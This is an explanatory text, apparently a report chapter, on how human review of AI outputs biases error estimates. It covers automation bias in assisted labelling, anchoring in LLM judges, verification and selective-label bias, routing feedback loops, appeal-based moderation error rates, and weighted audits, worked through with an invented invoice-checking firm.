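Counting reviewers' changes also doesn't show whether the model influenced their answers. *ROBoto2* (2025) describes a tool that drafts assessments of how far clinical trial results might be biased. The study could count the changes that experts made to the drafts, but it could not rule out that the drafts had influenced the experts' answers.

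### Ways of collecting labels

Having annotators correct the model's answers may not save time, since annotators in the New York experiment were no faster with suggestions. A firm can also use a model to reduce the work without showing anyone its answers. *A Large-Scale Study of Relevance Assessments with Large Language Models* (2024) reports a test of this at TREC, a long-running evaluation of search systems organised by the US standards institute NIST. A tool called Umbrela, based on GPT-4o, discarded the passages it labelled irrelevant to a search, which left the human assessors about 40% fewer to read. Some assessors then judged the remaining passages without seeing Umbrela's labels. However, no person sees the relevant passages that the tool wrongly discards. The invented firm could save time more safely by having software find the order and place it next to the invoice, with the model's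 yes or no hidden.

Another procedure is to have people judge before they see the model's answer. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 150 people who read witness statements about three imaginary crimes. About half rated the probability of guilt as high, medium or low before seeing what they believed was an AI's assessment, and the rest did so afterwards. In the last of the three cases, where the assessment contradicted the statements, 66.2% of those who judged first gave the right answer, against 36.8% of those who had already seen the assessment.

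The advantage did not last. When the people who had judged first saw the wrong assessment and had to confirm or change it, only 43.2% gave the right answer, compared with 34.2% of the other group at the same step. That difference could easily be due to chance. In a second experiment, with 260 people and nine cases, those who judged first again gave better initial judgements. But only about 30% of each group were right in all three misleading cases once they could see the AI's assessment.

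Judging before seeing the model's answer therefore helps only if the reviewer's first answer becomes the label. The invented firm's software should save that answer before showing the model's. If the reviewer later changes their mind, the software should send the case to a third person instead of overwriting the first answer. Labels made this way may be less accurate when the model is right. In the first experiment by Agudo and colleagues, people who saw correct assessments before judging did better than those who judged first, but there was no clear difference in the larger second experiment.

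Checking the model's answers after people have given their own can reveal things that people missed. *WhoSaidIt* (2026) labelled what short texts in several languages reveal about the speaker. Annotators gave their own answers before seeing a language model's, and an expert then reviewed a set of cases chosen mainly for disagreements. The model had correctly picked up some clues that annotators had missed, such as an Italian remark that something "doesn't look vegetarian".

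Re-examining only the disagreements favours the model, however. If the expert sides with the model, its score goes up, and if not, the score stays the same. Where the annotator and the model made the same mistake, nobody rechecks the label, and the model's answer is still counted as correct. The firm should therefore also recheck a random sample of the cases where the annotator and the model agreed. *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (2026) suggests a similar control for cases that no model has flagged.

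Blind labelling keeps the model's answer from influencing the label, but the labeller has to do all the work. Labelling a small sample blind and using it to check the other labels may be enough. *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (2026) did this with pictures in which annotators normally saw a proposed name for each object. Comparing their answers with a small set made without proposals showed how much the proposals had swayed them. The effect varied with how ambiguous the objects were and was almost absent in some datasets. Using the comparison to correct the labels brought them closer to the blind ones, mainly in the datasets that had a bias. The invented firm would need blind labels for each main type of invoice, because reviewers might defer to the model on some types, such as foreign-currency invoices, and not on others.

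A safeguard that takes less work is to make reviewers choose from all the possible answers instead of approving or rejecting the model's. Tan, Jaggi and colleagues (2026), in *Project KALEIDOSCOPE*, built this into an evaluation tool at GovTech, the Singapore government's technology agency. Reviewers see the model's label but must select their own from the full list. Tan and colleagues did not test whether this reduces automation bias, and the experiments with parsers and conversation themes give little reason to expect that it does. The MIT students had to approve words actively, and the New York annotators who saw a list of suggestions still had to tick themes on the full form, but the suggestions swayed both groups. The extra click takes almost no time, so the firm might as well require it, but it should not treat the resulting labels as independent.

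### Checking a language model that grades answers

Organisations face the same choice when they use a language model to judge other models' answers. They usually have people grade a sample, compare the judge's grades with theirs, and let the judge grade the rest if the agreement is good enough. If the people saw a judge's grade before giving their own, some of that agreement may come from people deferring to the judge.

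In KALEIDOSCOPE, a judge qualifies if its macro F1, the average of its F1 scores for each possible grade, exceeds 0.5 on the human labels. Reviewers see a preliminary judge's verdict when they assign those labels. With two equally common grades, random guessing would give a macro F1 of about 0.5, so if the displayed verdict influences reviewers even slightly, it could help a poor judge qualify. Tan and colleagues present the threshold as a local quality check, not a guarantee, and advise teams to choose one that suits their purpose.

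Dietz (2026), in *Human-in-the-Loop Nugget Annotation for Accountable LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, objects to both common ways of getting human grades. People who verify and correct a judge's grade tend to rubber-stamp it, which does more damage if the organisation then trains or calibrates the judge on their corrections. People who grade blind have to reduce a long answer to a single number without help, so their grades are inconsistent and hard to interpret.

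The case against verifying and correcting is sound, but part of it rests on a misreading. *How (not) to Incorporate Humans into LLM-evaluation?*, an essay that makes the same argument, cites Agudo and colleagues as finding that people who see a system's answer first usually agree with it blindly. But only 25 of the 150 participants in the first experiment accepted the wrong assessment when asked to confirm or change it, and Agudo and colleagues report no excessive compliance. Another 58 gave the right answer, so the other 67 must have chosen "medium". A wrong suggestion can therefore spoil a label even when the person rejects it, and counting how often people agreed with the judge would miss this.

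Even in blind grading, graders' standards can change as they work. In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) call this criteria drift. They watched it happen as nine practitioners graded the output of a model that picked out well-known people and other entities from tweets. Some added criteria when they saw a new kind of bad output. Two at first failed any output that included something other than a proper noun, but later accepted outputs in which most of the entities were proper nouns. One gave bad grades to outputs that did not seem bad, to be consistent with earlier grades.

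Grades from the beginning and end of such a session follow different rules. The practitioners also adjusted their rules to what the model typically produced, so the model could influence their grades even when nobody suggested one. A practice round would help, preferably with outputs from several models. The graders could then write down their criteria, regrade the practice cases and keep the criteria fixed for the test set. One participant in the study by Shankar and colleagues wanted the tool to make everyone look at 20 examples before starting. The invented firm's clerks, for instance, would have to decide in advance whether an invoice two cents over the order counts as a match.

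Dietz proposes that experts list what a good answer must contain and leave only the matching to a language model. The expert reads answers from several systems, in random order and with the systems' names hidden, and highlights or notes the important points. Each point becomes an item that an answer must have, should have or should avoid. In an example about the world's growing demand for avocados, one item is the rise in crime around the trade in Mexico. The model may help phrase the items but may not propose any. It then checks which items each answer contains, and people can trace every part of the final score back to an expert's decision.

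The method takes a lot of expert time. *DoGMaTiQ* (2026) points out that people writing such lists have to learn about each topic, read documents on it and distil what matters, so the work does not extend easily to new topics. Organisers of large evaluations still consider it worthwhile. *Overview of the TREC 2025 RAGTIME Track* (2026) describes using lists curated by people, which human assessors matched to short reports and software matched to long ones. Dietz describes a prototype but does not measure whether it produces more accurate scores. Experts who draw their items from the systems' answers may also miss a point that every system left out.

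A yes-or-no question about an invoice doesn't need such a list, but the firm could similarly break it into parts. A clerk who had to enter the quantities on the order and the invoice would have typed 10 and 12 for the chairs.

Some evidence suggests that human grades add little. In the TREC study, ranking the search systems by Umbrela's labels gave nearly the same order as ranking them by labels that assessors had made entirely by hand (Kendall's tau was 0.89, where 1 means identical order). The rankings did not obviously improve when assessors edited Umbrela's labels or judged a filtered set blind, but each procedure covered only about 30 search topics, and the topics differed between procedures.

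That result holds only if the systems don't use the judge themselves. In *LLM-Evaluation Tropes*, Dietz, Zendel and colleagues (2025) used Umbrela's grades to re-sort the results of the 60 best search systems from the same evaluation. This improved the results, as measured by human labels. But when Umbrela also did the scoring, its labels and the human ones ranked 18% of system pairs in a different order, up from 8%. Twelve systems scored above 0.95 out of 1 by Umbrela's labels, but only 0.68 to 0.72 by human ones. Like Model A in the invented example, these systems scored higher because they shared the labels' mistakes.

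Adding another judge helps only if that judge also can't see earlier grades. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) gave language-model judges an earlier grade as background information. On company data with human labels, the earlier grade prevented 48% of the corrections the judges would otherwise have made and turned about 10% of their correct judgements into wrong ones.

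Even a small set of blind human labels can show where a judge fails. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) used two models as judges to look for wrong labels in a collection of difficult pictures, then compared their joint verdicts with one annotator's blind labels. The judges had found almost none of the wrong labels among pictures from one source but about two thirds of those among the rest, a difference that an average over the whole collection would have hidden.

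### When assisted labels are better

If a model is more accurate than the people labelling the data, its suggestions will mostly move them towards the right answer. This may have happened to some extent in the New York experiment, where the unassisted annotators often disagreed with one another. Some of the rise in F1 from .47 to .79 could therefore reflect better labels, but the F1 scores alone don't show how much of it came from annotators copying the model. In the parser experiment, the harm came mainly from mistakes peculiar to one parser. Where both parsers gave the same answer and a reviewer approved it, the handmade labels won only 52 to 58% of comparisons.

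*English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* offers stronger evidence for assisted labels. Word sense disambiguation is the task of deciding which dictionary meaning a word has in a sentence. Language models relabelled SemCor, a collection used to train systems for this task, and changed 21% of the labels. Older kinds of system scored higher when trained on the new labels, even on test sets that people had labelled without help from any of the models in the study. If the new labels had only reproduced the relabelling model's quirks, the systems should have done worse on those tests. Two separate relabelling models also made nearly the same corrections.

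To get comparable evidence, the invented firm could check assisted and blind labels against facts that neither the model nor the clerks had when they answered, such as delivery records and suppliers' replies to queries. Where the two kinds of label differ, an expert could choose between them without knowing which was assisted. The firm could also have two groups label the same invoices, with one group seeing the old model's answers and the other seeing Model B's. If both sets of labels ranked the models in the same order, the suggestions probably wouldn't be distorting the comparison much. If each model beat the other on the labels made with its own help, as the parsers did, the firm could not use either set to choose between them.

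More accurate labels are not always better for comparing models. Suppose the firm's clerks, working blind, got only 85% of the 2,000 invoices right, while the reviewers' final answers are 88.5% right. The reviewers' answers would be better for deciding which invoices to pay. But if the clerks' mistakes were unrelated to the models', the blind labels would give the old model an expected score of 67.5%, Models A and B 78% each and a perfect model 85%, which is the right order. Clerks and models may well make mistakes on the same difficult invoices, so the firm should have a specialist label those. It could keep using the reviewers' answers for payments and have a random sample of 500 invoices labelled blind, which would normally be enough to tell a model that is 75% accurate from one that is 90% accurate.

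## Accounting for the cases no reviewer sees

Even if the hypothetical firm's reviewers made no mistakes, they would correct only 500 of the month's 800 errors. The other 300 are among the 8,000 auto-accepted invoices, which nobody opens, so the firm cannot count them. Through seeded errors, blind second review and careful labelling, the firm can learn more about its review queue, but nothing about the errors in invoices routed around it.

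### What each route leaves out

The invented firm sends reviewers only the invoices with low confidence scores, so its log lacks the mistakes the model makes with high confidence. Many of these may be systematic. For example, if one supplier prices goods by the dozen and the model hasn't learned this, it may misjudge all of that supplier's invoices with high confidence, and no reviewer will see them. The number of errors that go unreviewed depends on how well the score separates right answers from wrong ones. If the score were no better than chance, the 2,000 reviewed invoices would contain about 160 errors instead of 500.

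With content filters, fraud detectors and medical screening tests, people usually review only the cases the model flags, so they can correct its false alarms but never see what it missed. A team that tunes the model from its review log will find only reasons to flag less, because every mistake recorded there is a false alarm.

Other organisations wait for complaints. People complain only if they notice the mistake, mind it, know where to complain and think it worth the trouble. They seldom complain about mistakes in their favour. A supplier will phone if the invented model wrongly outputs "no" and the firm holds back a payment, but probably won't if the firm pays for twelve chairs after receiving ten.

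A thumbs-down button under a chatbot's answer takes less effort than a complaint, but the user still has to recognise the error. Someone who asks a question because they don't know the answer is badly placed to do so. People can also press the button because a correct answer was unwelcome, and silence may mean that the user was satisfied, gave up or never looked at the buttons. (Developers use these ratings as a training signal too, which creates further problems.)

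Using several routes together catches more errors, because each route misses different ones, but some errors escape them all. If the model's confidence on the chair invoice had been high, no reviewer would have opened it, and the supplier would have had no reason to complain.

### Verification bias

Medical researchers call one form of this problem verification bias. They measure a diagnostic test's accuracy by comparing its results with those of a more reliable procedure, such as a biopsy. Because biopsies are invasive and expensive, doctors order them mainly for patients whose first test was positive. Patients whom the test wrongly cleared seldom have the biopsy that would reveal the mistake, so the test appears to detect a larger share of disease than it does.

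A hypothetical moderation filter scans 1,000 posts and flags 100. Moderators, who in this example are always right, check the flagged posts and find that 60 break the rules. Another 45 violations are among the 900 unflagged posts, which nobody checks.

| Invented filter | Breaks the rules | Within the rules | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged and checked | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| Not flagged, not checked | 45 | 855 | 900 |
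| All posts | 105 | 895 | 1,000 |

The filter's precision is 60%, because 60 of the 100 flagged posts break the rules. The platform can measure this correctly, since moderators checked all 100 posts. Recall also depends on the violations the filter missed. The filter flagged every violation the platform knows of, so measured recall is 60 of 60, or 100%. True recall is 60 of 105, or 57%.

The same gap in the data makes the filter look far too harsh on harmless posts. Moderators saw only the 40 harmless posts that the filter had flagged, so judging by the checked posts alone, it flags every harmless post. It actually flags 40 of 895, or about 4%.

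Checking some unflagged posts helps only if the platform accounts for the fraction it checked. Suppose moderators check a random 100 of the 900 unflagged posts and find five violations. If the platform just adds these to the 60 it already knew of, it calculates recall as 60 of 65, or 92%. But each checked post represents nine unflagged posts, so the five violations suggest about 45 misses among the 900, which brings the estimate back to 60 of 105, or 57%.

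Developers of medical models have often mistakenly assumed that patients who weren't tested for a disease don't have it. Chang and Wiens (2024), in *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels*, cite several models trained on data labeled this way, including some for sepsis. The harm is greater when doctors test some groups less than others, which Chang and Wiens call disparate censorship. For example, doctors test women too little for cardiovascular disease, so a model trained on the resulting records may recommend tests for women less often than for men.

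The same could happen with invoices. Suppose the model got 8% of both domestic and foreign invoices wrong, but reviewers checked a random 40% of the domestic invoices and 10% of the foreign ones. Even if they caught every error in the invoices they checked, the log would show errors in 3.2% of domestic invoices and 0.8% of foreign ones. The firm might conclude that the model was four times as reliable on foreign invoices, when reviewers had only checked a smaller share of them.

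### Selective labels

A moderation filter's output determines which cases reviewers check. In the selective labels problem, whether anyone learns the outcome depends instead on a human decision. For example, if a judge refuses bail, nobody finds out whether the defendant would have committed an offence while free.

De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, describe how this affects a model. Let *X* be the recorded information about a case, *Y* the outcome, and *D* the human decision, with *D* = 1 when the decision allows the outcome to be seen. The developer wants to estimate P(*Y* | *X*), the chance of the outcome given the record, but the data only allow an estimate of P(*Y* | *X*, *D* = 1), the chance of the outcome given both the record and a decision that allowed the outcome to be seen.

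They studied the problem with 83,311 referrals to the child-protection hotline in Allegheny County, from the years before staff there had risk scores. The outcome was whether the child was placed outside the home within two years, which the county could know only for calls that staff had investigated. A model trained on the investigated calls gave fairly low risks to the calls that staff had confidently dismissed, which was reassuring. The researchers then altered the data to represent staff who investigate at the slightest suspicion, so that every dismissed call really was harmless. This time the model overrated the risk of the dismissed calls. Testing it on the investigated calls did not reveal the error, because the calls it misjudged so badly had all been dismissed.

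Statisticians can correct for selective labels if two conditions hold. First, every kind of case must have some chance of being labelled, which is called positivity. Second, among cases with the same recorded information, whether a case is labelled must be unrelated to its outcome. An analyst can then weight each labelled case by one divided by its chance of being labelled. For example, a reviewed invoice that had a one-in-five chance of review counts as five invoices.

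Routing by confidence meets the second condition and fails the first. The invented firm's rule depends only on a logged score, so no hidden reason influences which invoices reviewers see. But 8,000 invoices have no chance of review, and weighting the other 2,000 can't make them represent invoices unlike any of them. Chang and Wiens point out that sharp cut-offs leave the same kind of gap in medical data, where a patient either has the symptoms that call for a test or doesn't. Very small chances of review also cause problems, because an invoice with a 1% chance would count as a hundred, and a single mistake could move the whole estimate.

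When people choose the cases themselves, either condition can fail. Some cases always get the same decision, such as those of New Hampshire defendants who are legally ineligible for bail. Other decisions depend on unrecorded information. *Ground(less) Truth* (Guerdan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes the recorded information a model can use from the context only the human decision-maker has, such as a test result a doctor has just seen or what a caller told a social worker by phone.

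Suppose the invented firm's clerks open 400 of the 8,000 auto-accepted invoices because the warehouse called about faulty deliveries, and 60 of the 400 turn out to be wrong. The calls are not in the log. An analyst who sees that clerks opened one in twenty auto-accepted invoices will multiply the 60 errors by 20 and estimate 1,200, four times the true number. If the clerks had instead opened invoices from suppliers they knew to be careful and found four errors, the same method would have given 80. Better software would not help, because the invoices the clerks chose look the same as the others in the records.

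Where the first condition fails, De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest learning from the experts' consistency. They trained a model to predict whether staff would investigate a call. When the predicted chance was below 5%, they took the dismissal as evidence that the child was not at risk and used it as the label. In the altered data, this repaired the risk estimates for dismissed calls. The method works only if experts are right when they agree. A later paper, *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (De-Arteaga, Jeanselme and colleagues, 2021), uses a more elaborate version of the method and acknowledges that experts may also agree because they share a mistake or prejudice, which the records alone cannot rule out.

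The invented firm couldn't use this method in any case. No expert judged the auto-accepted invoices, so the only available labels are the model's own answers, and using them would assume that the model was right. Chang and Wiens propose a different method for untested patients, which alternates between estimating the missing labels and refitting the model. It performed well under biased testing in simulations and in a sepsis task based on real records, but it too provides no information about patients who had no chance of being tested.

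An analyst who assumes nothing about the missing cases can still state a range. For the invented filter, the 900 unchecked posts could contain from 0 to 900 violations, so recall lies between 6% and 100%. For the invoices, a firm that knew of all 500 errors in the queue could say only that the model error rate was between 5% and 85%. These ranges are too wide to be much use for monitoring.

Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026), in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, study algorithms that must be both accurate and fair to two groups. In some cases, the known outcomes are enough to find an algorithm that is more accurate for both groups than the existing one and no less fair, whatever the missing outcomes are. But to measure the tradeoff between accuracy and fairness exactly, they need much the same two conditions as other researchers. An audit sample meets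 both conditions by design, because the firm selects cases at random with known probabilities.

### When the firm moves the threshold

Routing also affects comparisons over time. Suppose the invented firm starts reviewing the 4,000 lowest-scoring invoices each month instead of 2,000. The larger queue contains 620 of the same 800 errors. The model has not changed, and reviewers still catch 60% of wrong answers and needlessly change 2% of right ones.

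| Invented example | 2,000 reviewed | 4,000 reviewed |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs in the queue | 500 | 620 |
| Errors caught | 300 | 372 |
| Right answers wrongly changed | 30 | 68 |
| Correction rate, reviewed cases | 330 of 2,000 = 16.5% | 440 of 4,000 = 11.0% |
| Correction rate, all cases | 330 of 10,000 = 3.3% | 440 of 10,000 = 4.4% |
| Model error rate | 800 of 10,000 = 8.0% | 800 of 10,000 = 8.0% |
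| Residual error rate | 530 of 10,000 = 5.3% | 496 of 10,000 = 5.0% |

The correction rate among reviewed cases falls by a third because only 120 of the 2,000 invoices added to the review queue are wrong, a smaller share than among those already in it. The rate among all cases rises by a third because reviewers checked more invoices and so made more corrections. A manager will think that the model has improved or got worse depending on which rate they follow.

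Reviewing 2,000 more invoices had a small benefit. Reviewers caught another 72 errors but introduced 38, a net reduction of 34, or about one for every 59 invoices. In the original queue, the net reduction had been about one for every seven. The firm could not have worked out this difference from the two correction rates alone.

A fairer comparison uses the same slice of invoices each time. Among the 2,000 lowest-scoring invoices, reviewers change 16.5% both before and after the move. This works as long as the model and the mix of invoices stay the same. A new model may score the same invoices quite differently, and then the lowest-scoring 2,000 are no longer the same kind of case. In Yorke's experiment, GPT-4o's scores differed this way when only its configuration changed. The Bureau of Labor Statistics would face a similar difficulty if it compared correction rates from before and after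 it changed its classification scheme in 2023.

### The routing loop

So far the firm has set its threshold without using the correction rate. If it uses that rate to decide how much to review, it creates a feedback loop. When there are few corrections, less review seems justified. Reviewers then find fewer errors, so the log contains even fewer corrections.

Suppose the invented firm considers a correction rate of 3.3% of all invoices low and halves the original queue to 1,000. If those 1,000 invoices contain 320 errors, reviewers will make 206 changes and the correction rate will fall to 2.1%. The residual error rate will rise from 5.3% to 6.2%, but the firm may take the lower correction rate as a reason to cut the queue again. The correction rate among reviewed invoices will rise from 16.5% to 20.6%, because the invoices still in the queue are the most doubtful. A firm that watched the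 rate among reviewed invoices instead might notice that it had cut too far.

That warning disappears if the firm decides separately for each supplier. Suppose it stops reviewing a supplier after a month without corrections, and some suppliers each have four invoices in the queue every month, one of them wrongly judged. Reviewers with a 60% catch rate miss that error 40% of the time, and if they also make no needless changes, the firm stops reviewing the supplier. After three months, it will have stopped reviewing about 78% of these suppliers, or about 94% with the complacent reviewers' catch rate of 40%. Suppliers outside the queue produce no corrections, so the firm has no evidence in the log for bringing them back.

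*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2018), the best-known study of a loop like this, examined software that sends officers where past records show the most crime. Officers discover crimes where they patrol, the discoveries go into the records, and the software sends officers back. The researchers modelled this as an urn that holds balls of a different colour for each neighbourhood. The colour of the ball drawn each day determines where officers patrol, and any crime they find adds another ball of that colour. If two neighbourhoods have equal crime, early luck determines how patrols are eventually divided between them. In the simulations, police could keep returning to the same areas regardless of the true crime rates.

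Crimes reported by residents weakened the loop but did not remove it. Adjusting the records for how likely officers were to have been in each place did remove it, by the same reasoning as weighting an invoice by its chance of review. That adjustment requires the police to visit every neighbourhood at least occasionally. Likewise, the invented firm would have to keep reviewing a random sample of invoices from every supplier, however good the supplier's record. Complaints could not replace those checks, because suppliers would report wrongly refused payments but not overpayments.

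### Error rates based on appeals

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), a law on online platforms, requires companies to publish indicators of the accuracy and possible error rate of their automated moderation. In its first report under the law, TikTok (2023) put the error rate for videos and ads in September 2023 at about 6%. It based this figure on appeals, without a random check, counting a decision as an error if it reinstated the video or ad after an appeal and as accurate if the appeal failed. Read literally, this makes 6% the share of appeals that succeeded, though the wording leaves the denominator unclear.

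The error rate in TikTok's second report, for October to December 2023, was 1.4%. TikTok said it had counted a broader range of automated actions this time, including restrictions as well as removals. It now defined an error as a decision that was "overturned", but did not say how that happened. The same report counts 1,588,819 appeals from people who had uploaded content and 945,095 reversals, which would be a success rate of about 59%. TikTok warns that the two numbers do not cover exactly the same cases, because some appeals run from one period into the next. Both numbers also include decisions made by people. Neither reason could plausibly account for the gap between 59% and 1.4%.

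The 1.4% probably has a much larger denominator. The report lists about 6.4 million automatic removals and 60.7 million restrictions of all kinds, and 945,095 is 1.4% of their sum. TikTok does not show its calculation, so the match could be a coincidence. But if TikTok calculated the figure this way, it counted every decision that nobody successfully appealed as correct, as the invented firm did with its auto-accepted invoices. Either way, the fall from 6% to 1.4% is not evidence that moderation improved, because TikTok had changed what it counted.

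The error in such a figure depends on who appeals. Suppose the invented filter flags and removes 100 posts, 40 of them wrongly. Ten of the 40 wronged authors and five of the other 60 appeal, and moderators decide every appeal correctly. The platform then reverses ten removals, which is 67% of the 15 appealed and 10% of all 100. Neither percentage is close to the 40% of removals that were wrong.

National differences are equally hard to interpret. In TikTok's second report, the error rate ranged from 0.4% in Slovakia to 2.8% in Greece. The software may have worked less well on Greek content, or Greek users may have been more willing to appeal.

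Appeals also reveal few of the violations that a filter misses, because uploaders don't appeal when TikTok leaves their rule-breaking videos up. People who had reported someone else's content could appeal if TikTok took no action, and 221,090 such appeals led to 12,976 removals. But these appeals only cover content that someone saw and reported.

The much higher reversal rates from dispute systems are no better as estimates of the overall error rate. According to *Two Years of the Digital Services Act* (Pingen, 2026), platforms overturned about 30% of the 165 million moderation decisions that users contested with them. From April 2025 to March 2026, Appeals Centre Europe, an independent body that reviews such disputes, disagreed with the platform in 59% of the cases where it could see the content. People contest the decisions they think they can win, so both figures probably exaggerate how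 often platforms are wrong.

Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* uses a more informative measure, the share of all removals that were correct, which was above 90% on Facebook and above 87% on Instagram. A company can estimate this share from a random sample of all removals, appealed or not, but it doesn't account for violations that stayed up. Meta also reports its mistakes as a share of all content produced, which gives an error rate of less than one in a thousand, compared with roughly one in ten as a share of removals.

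Standard definitions would make such figures easier to compare, and the EU has introduced a common template. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2835* (2024) requires platforms to report accuracy, precision and recall, but the instructions specify all three "for automatically removed content". Removed content contains none of the violations that the software missed, so a platform that followed the instructions literally would report a recall of 100%, as the invented filter's owner did. The template also calls for an explanation of the platform's method and a separate estimate of how much illegal or rule-breaking content users were exposed to, which would require platforms to look beyond what they removed, but it does not require random checks of the software's decisions.

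The first reports on this template cover the second half of 2025. In *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026) examined the reports from the eight largest social media platforms and found problems of consistency and completeness in all of them. Some platforms had sent information to the EU's public database of moderation decisions that conflicted with their reports. Earlier studies they cite found that X, Facebook and Instagram reported extensive use of fully automated moderation, while their database entries described the actions as not fully automated. If a platform's records conflict about which decisions were automated, an error rate for automated decisions has no reliable denominator.

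Readers can't interpret a platform's published accuracy rate without knowing whether moderators confirmed a random sample of decisions or users just didn't get them overturned. This matters more as people review fewer decisions. Drecksler (2026), in *TikTok reports 189 million monthly users in the EU*, notes that TikTok removed about 104 million uploads in the first half of 2026, 94.1% of them without human review, and that its moderation staff for the region had shrunk from 6,354 in October 2024 to 3,738. Unless TikTok samples those 98 million automatic removals, a person will probably review one only if its uploader appeals.

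## Estimating the true error rate

To estimate its model's error rate, the hypothetical firm needs a random sample from every route. It first defines the rate it wants to measure, then divides the month's invoices by route and draws an audit sample from each. People judge the sample blind, and the firm weights the results and calculates their uncertainty.

The firm first has to choose which error rate to estimate, because that determines what it compares with the auditors' answers. It uses the model's original outputs for the model error rate and the outputs it finally used for the residual error rate. It also has to choose the period and the model version, and decide whether to measure errors by number of invoices or by amount of money. One wrong payment of $50,000 costs more than a hundred wrong payments of $5, but it barely changes the share of invoices that are wrong.

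For the review queue alone, the firm can estimate the true error rate without an audit, using only the log and a recent test of its reviewers.

### Correcting for imperfect reviewers

Let *e* be the share of outputs in the queue that are wrong. Reviewers change two kinds of output: wrong ones that they catch, which make up *s* × *e* of the queue, and right ones that they wrongly change, which make up *f* × (1 − *e*). The correction rate among reviewed cases, *r*, is the sum of the two:

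*r* = *s* × *e* + *f* × (1 − *e*)

Subtracting *f* from both sides gives *r* − *f* = *e* × (*s* − *f*), and so

*e* = (*r* − *f*) ÷ (*s* − *f*)

The invented firm has a correction rate of 16.5%, a catch rate of 60% and an overcorrection rate of 2%. The formula gives (16.5 − 2) ÷ (60 − 2), or 25%, as the true share of wrong outputs in the queue.

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) explains how epidemiologists use it. In epidemiological terms, a reviewer's change is a positive test, the catch rate is the test's sensitivity, and the overcorrection rate is one minus its specificity.

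The answer depends heavily on the catch rate. If *s* were 50%, the same log would imply that 30% of the queue was wrong, and if *s* were 70%, it would imply 21%. The firm's test with 100 seeded errors could not rule out either figure with much confidence, since its interval ran from 50% to 69%. Rogan and Gladen's variance formula takes this into account:

variance of *e* = [*r*(1 − *r*)/*n* + *e*² × *s*(1 − *s*)/*m*₁ + (1 − *e*)² × *f*(1 − *f*)/*m*₀] ÷ (*s* − *f*)²

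Here *n* is the number of reviewed cases, *m*₁ the number of seeded errors and *m*₀ the number of known-right test cases. With *n* = 2,000, *m*₁ = 100 and *m*₀ = 500, the 95% margin of error is about 5 percentage points either way. More than 60% of the variance comes from the 100 seeded errors, so the firm would narrow the margin more by adding seeded errors than by waiting for more reviewed cases.

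The catch rate and overcorrection rate must also match how the reviewers behaved when they produced the log. When the hypothetical reviewers became complacent, their correction rate fell to 10.75%. A firm that still assumed a catch rate of 60% and an overcorrection rate of 2% would calculate that only 15% of the queue was wrong, and would wrongly conclude that the model had improved. With the reviewers' new rates of 40% and 1%, the formula again gives 25%.

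If *s* equals *f*, the denominator is zero and the formula breaks down. Reviewers are then just as likely to change a right output as a wrong one, so their changes carry no information about errors. When *s* is only slightly larger than *f*, small mistakes in either rate change the estimate enormously. The formula can also give a negative error rate, which is impossible. If reviewers changed 1% of one supplier's invoices and the firm assumed an overcorrection rate of 2%, the estimate would be −1.7%. *Estimating cutoff values for diagnostic tests to achieve target specificity*, a study of antibody tests, replaces negative estimates with zero. That is reasonable for a published figure, but the firm should first check whether the assumed rates fit that supplier. Chance can also produce a negative estimate when the sample is small.

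Edwards and colleagues describe a study in East Africa in which 12 of 225 pregnant participants, or 5.3%, tested positive for HIV on a rapid test. In separate validation data, the test had detected 208 of 221 infections and wrongly flagged one of 32 uninfected people. The corrected estimate is 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 points, so the true rate could plausibly be close to zero or nearly 10%. If the test had wrongly flagged two uninfected people instead of one, the estimate would have been negative. When AI errors are rare, a reviewer's overcorrection rate therefore matters more than the catch rate, because most outputs are correct and even a small share of needless changes can outnumber the real corrections.

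### The weighted audit

The correction applies only to reviewed invoices, because nobody could change the auto-accepted ones. To cover both routes, the invented firm randomly samples 400 of its 8,000 auto-accepted invoices and 200 of its 2,000 reviewed ones. It hides the model's and reviewers' answers and mixes the 600 invoices together, so that the auditors can't tell which ones a colleague has already approved. The firm then compares the auditors' answers with the model's and finds that the model was wrong on 15 of the 400 auto-accepted invoices and 50 of the 200 reviewed ones.

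Dividing 65 errors by 600 invoices gives 10.8%, which is too high. A third of the audited invoices came from the queue, but only a fifth of the month's invoices did, and the queue holds the more doubtful cases. The firm corrects this with inverse-probability weighting, the method described earlier for selective labels. An auto-accepted invoice had a one-in-20 chance of being audited, so it counts as 20 invoices, while a reviewed invoice had a one-in-ten chance and counts as ten.

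| Invented audit | Auto-accepted | Reviewed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invoices in the month | 8,000 | 2,000 | 10,000 |
| Invoices audited | 400 | 200 | 600 |
| Weight of each audited invoice | 20 | 10 | |
| Model errors found | 15 | 50 | 65 |
| Estimated model errors in the month | 300 | 500 | 800 |
| Final outputs found to be wrong | 15 | 23 | 38 |
| Estimated wrong final outputs in the month | 300 | 230 | 530 |

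The estimated model error rate is 800 of 10,000, or 8.0%. To find the margin, the firm takes *p*(1 − *p*)/*n* for each route, where *p* is the error rate found there and *n* the number of checks. It multiplies each result by the square of that route's share of all invoices, then adds the two:

0.8² × 0.0375 × 0.9625/400 + 0.2² × 0.25 × 0.75/200 = 0.000095

The square root is about 0.98 percentage points, and 1.96 times that is 1.9 points. The firm can therefore report a model error rate of 8.0% ± 1.9 points. Halving the margin would take roughly four times as many checks.

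The same 600 checks give a residual error rate of 5.3% ± 1.7 points and a second estimate of the catch rate, because the firm can look up what the reviewers did with the 50 wrong outputs in their queue. If the reviewers had corrected 30 of them, the estimate would be 60%, with an interval from 46% to 72%. This interval is wider than the one from the seeded test, but the estimate uses the model's own errors, which the reviewers handled without knowing that an audit would follow.

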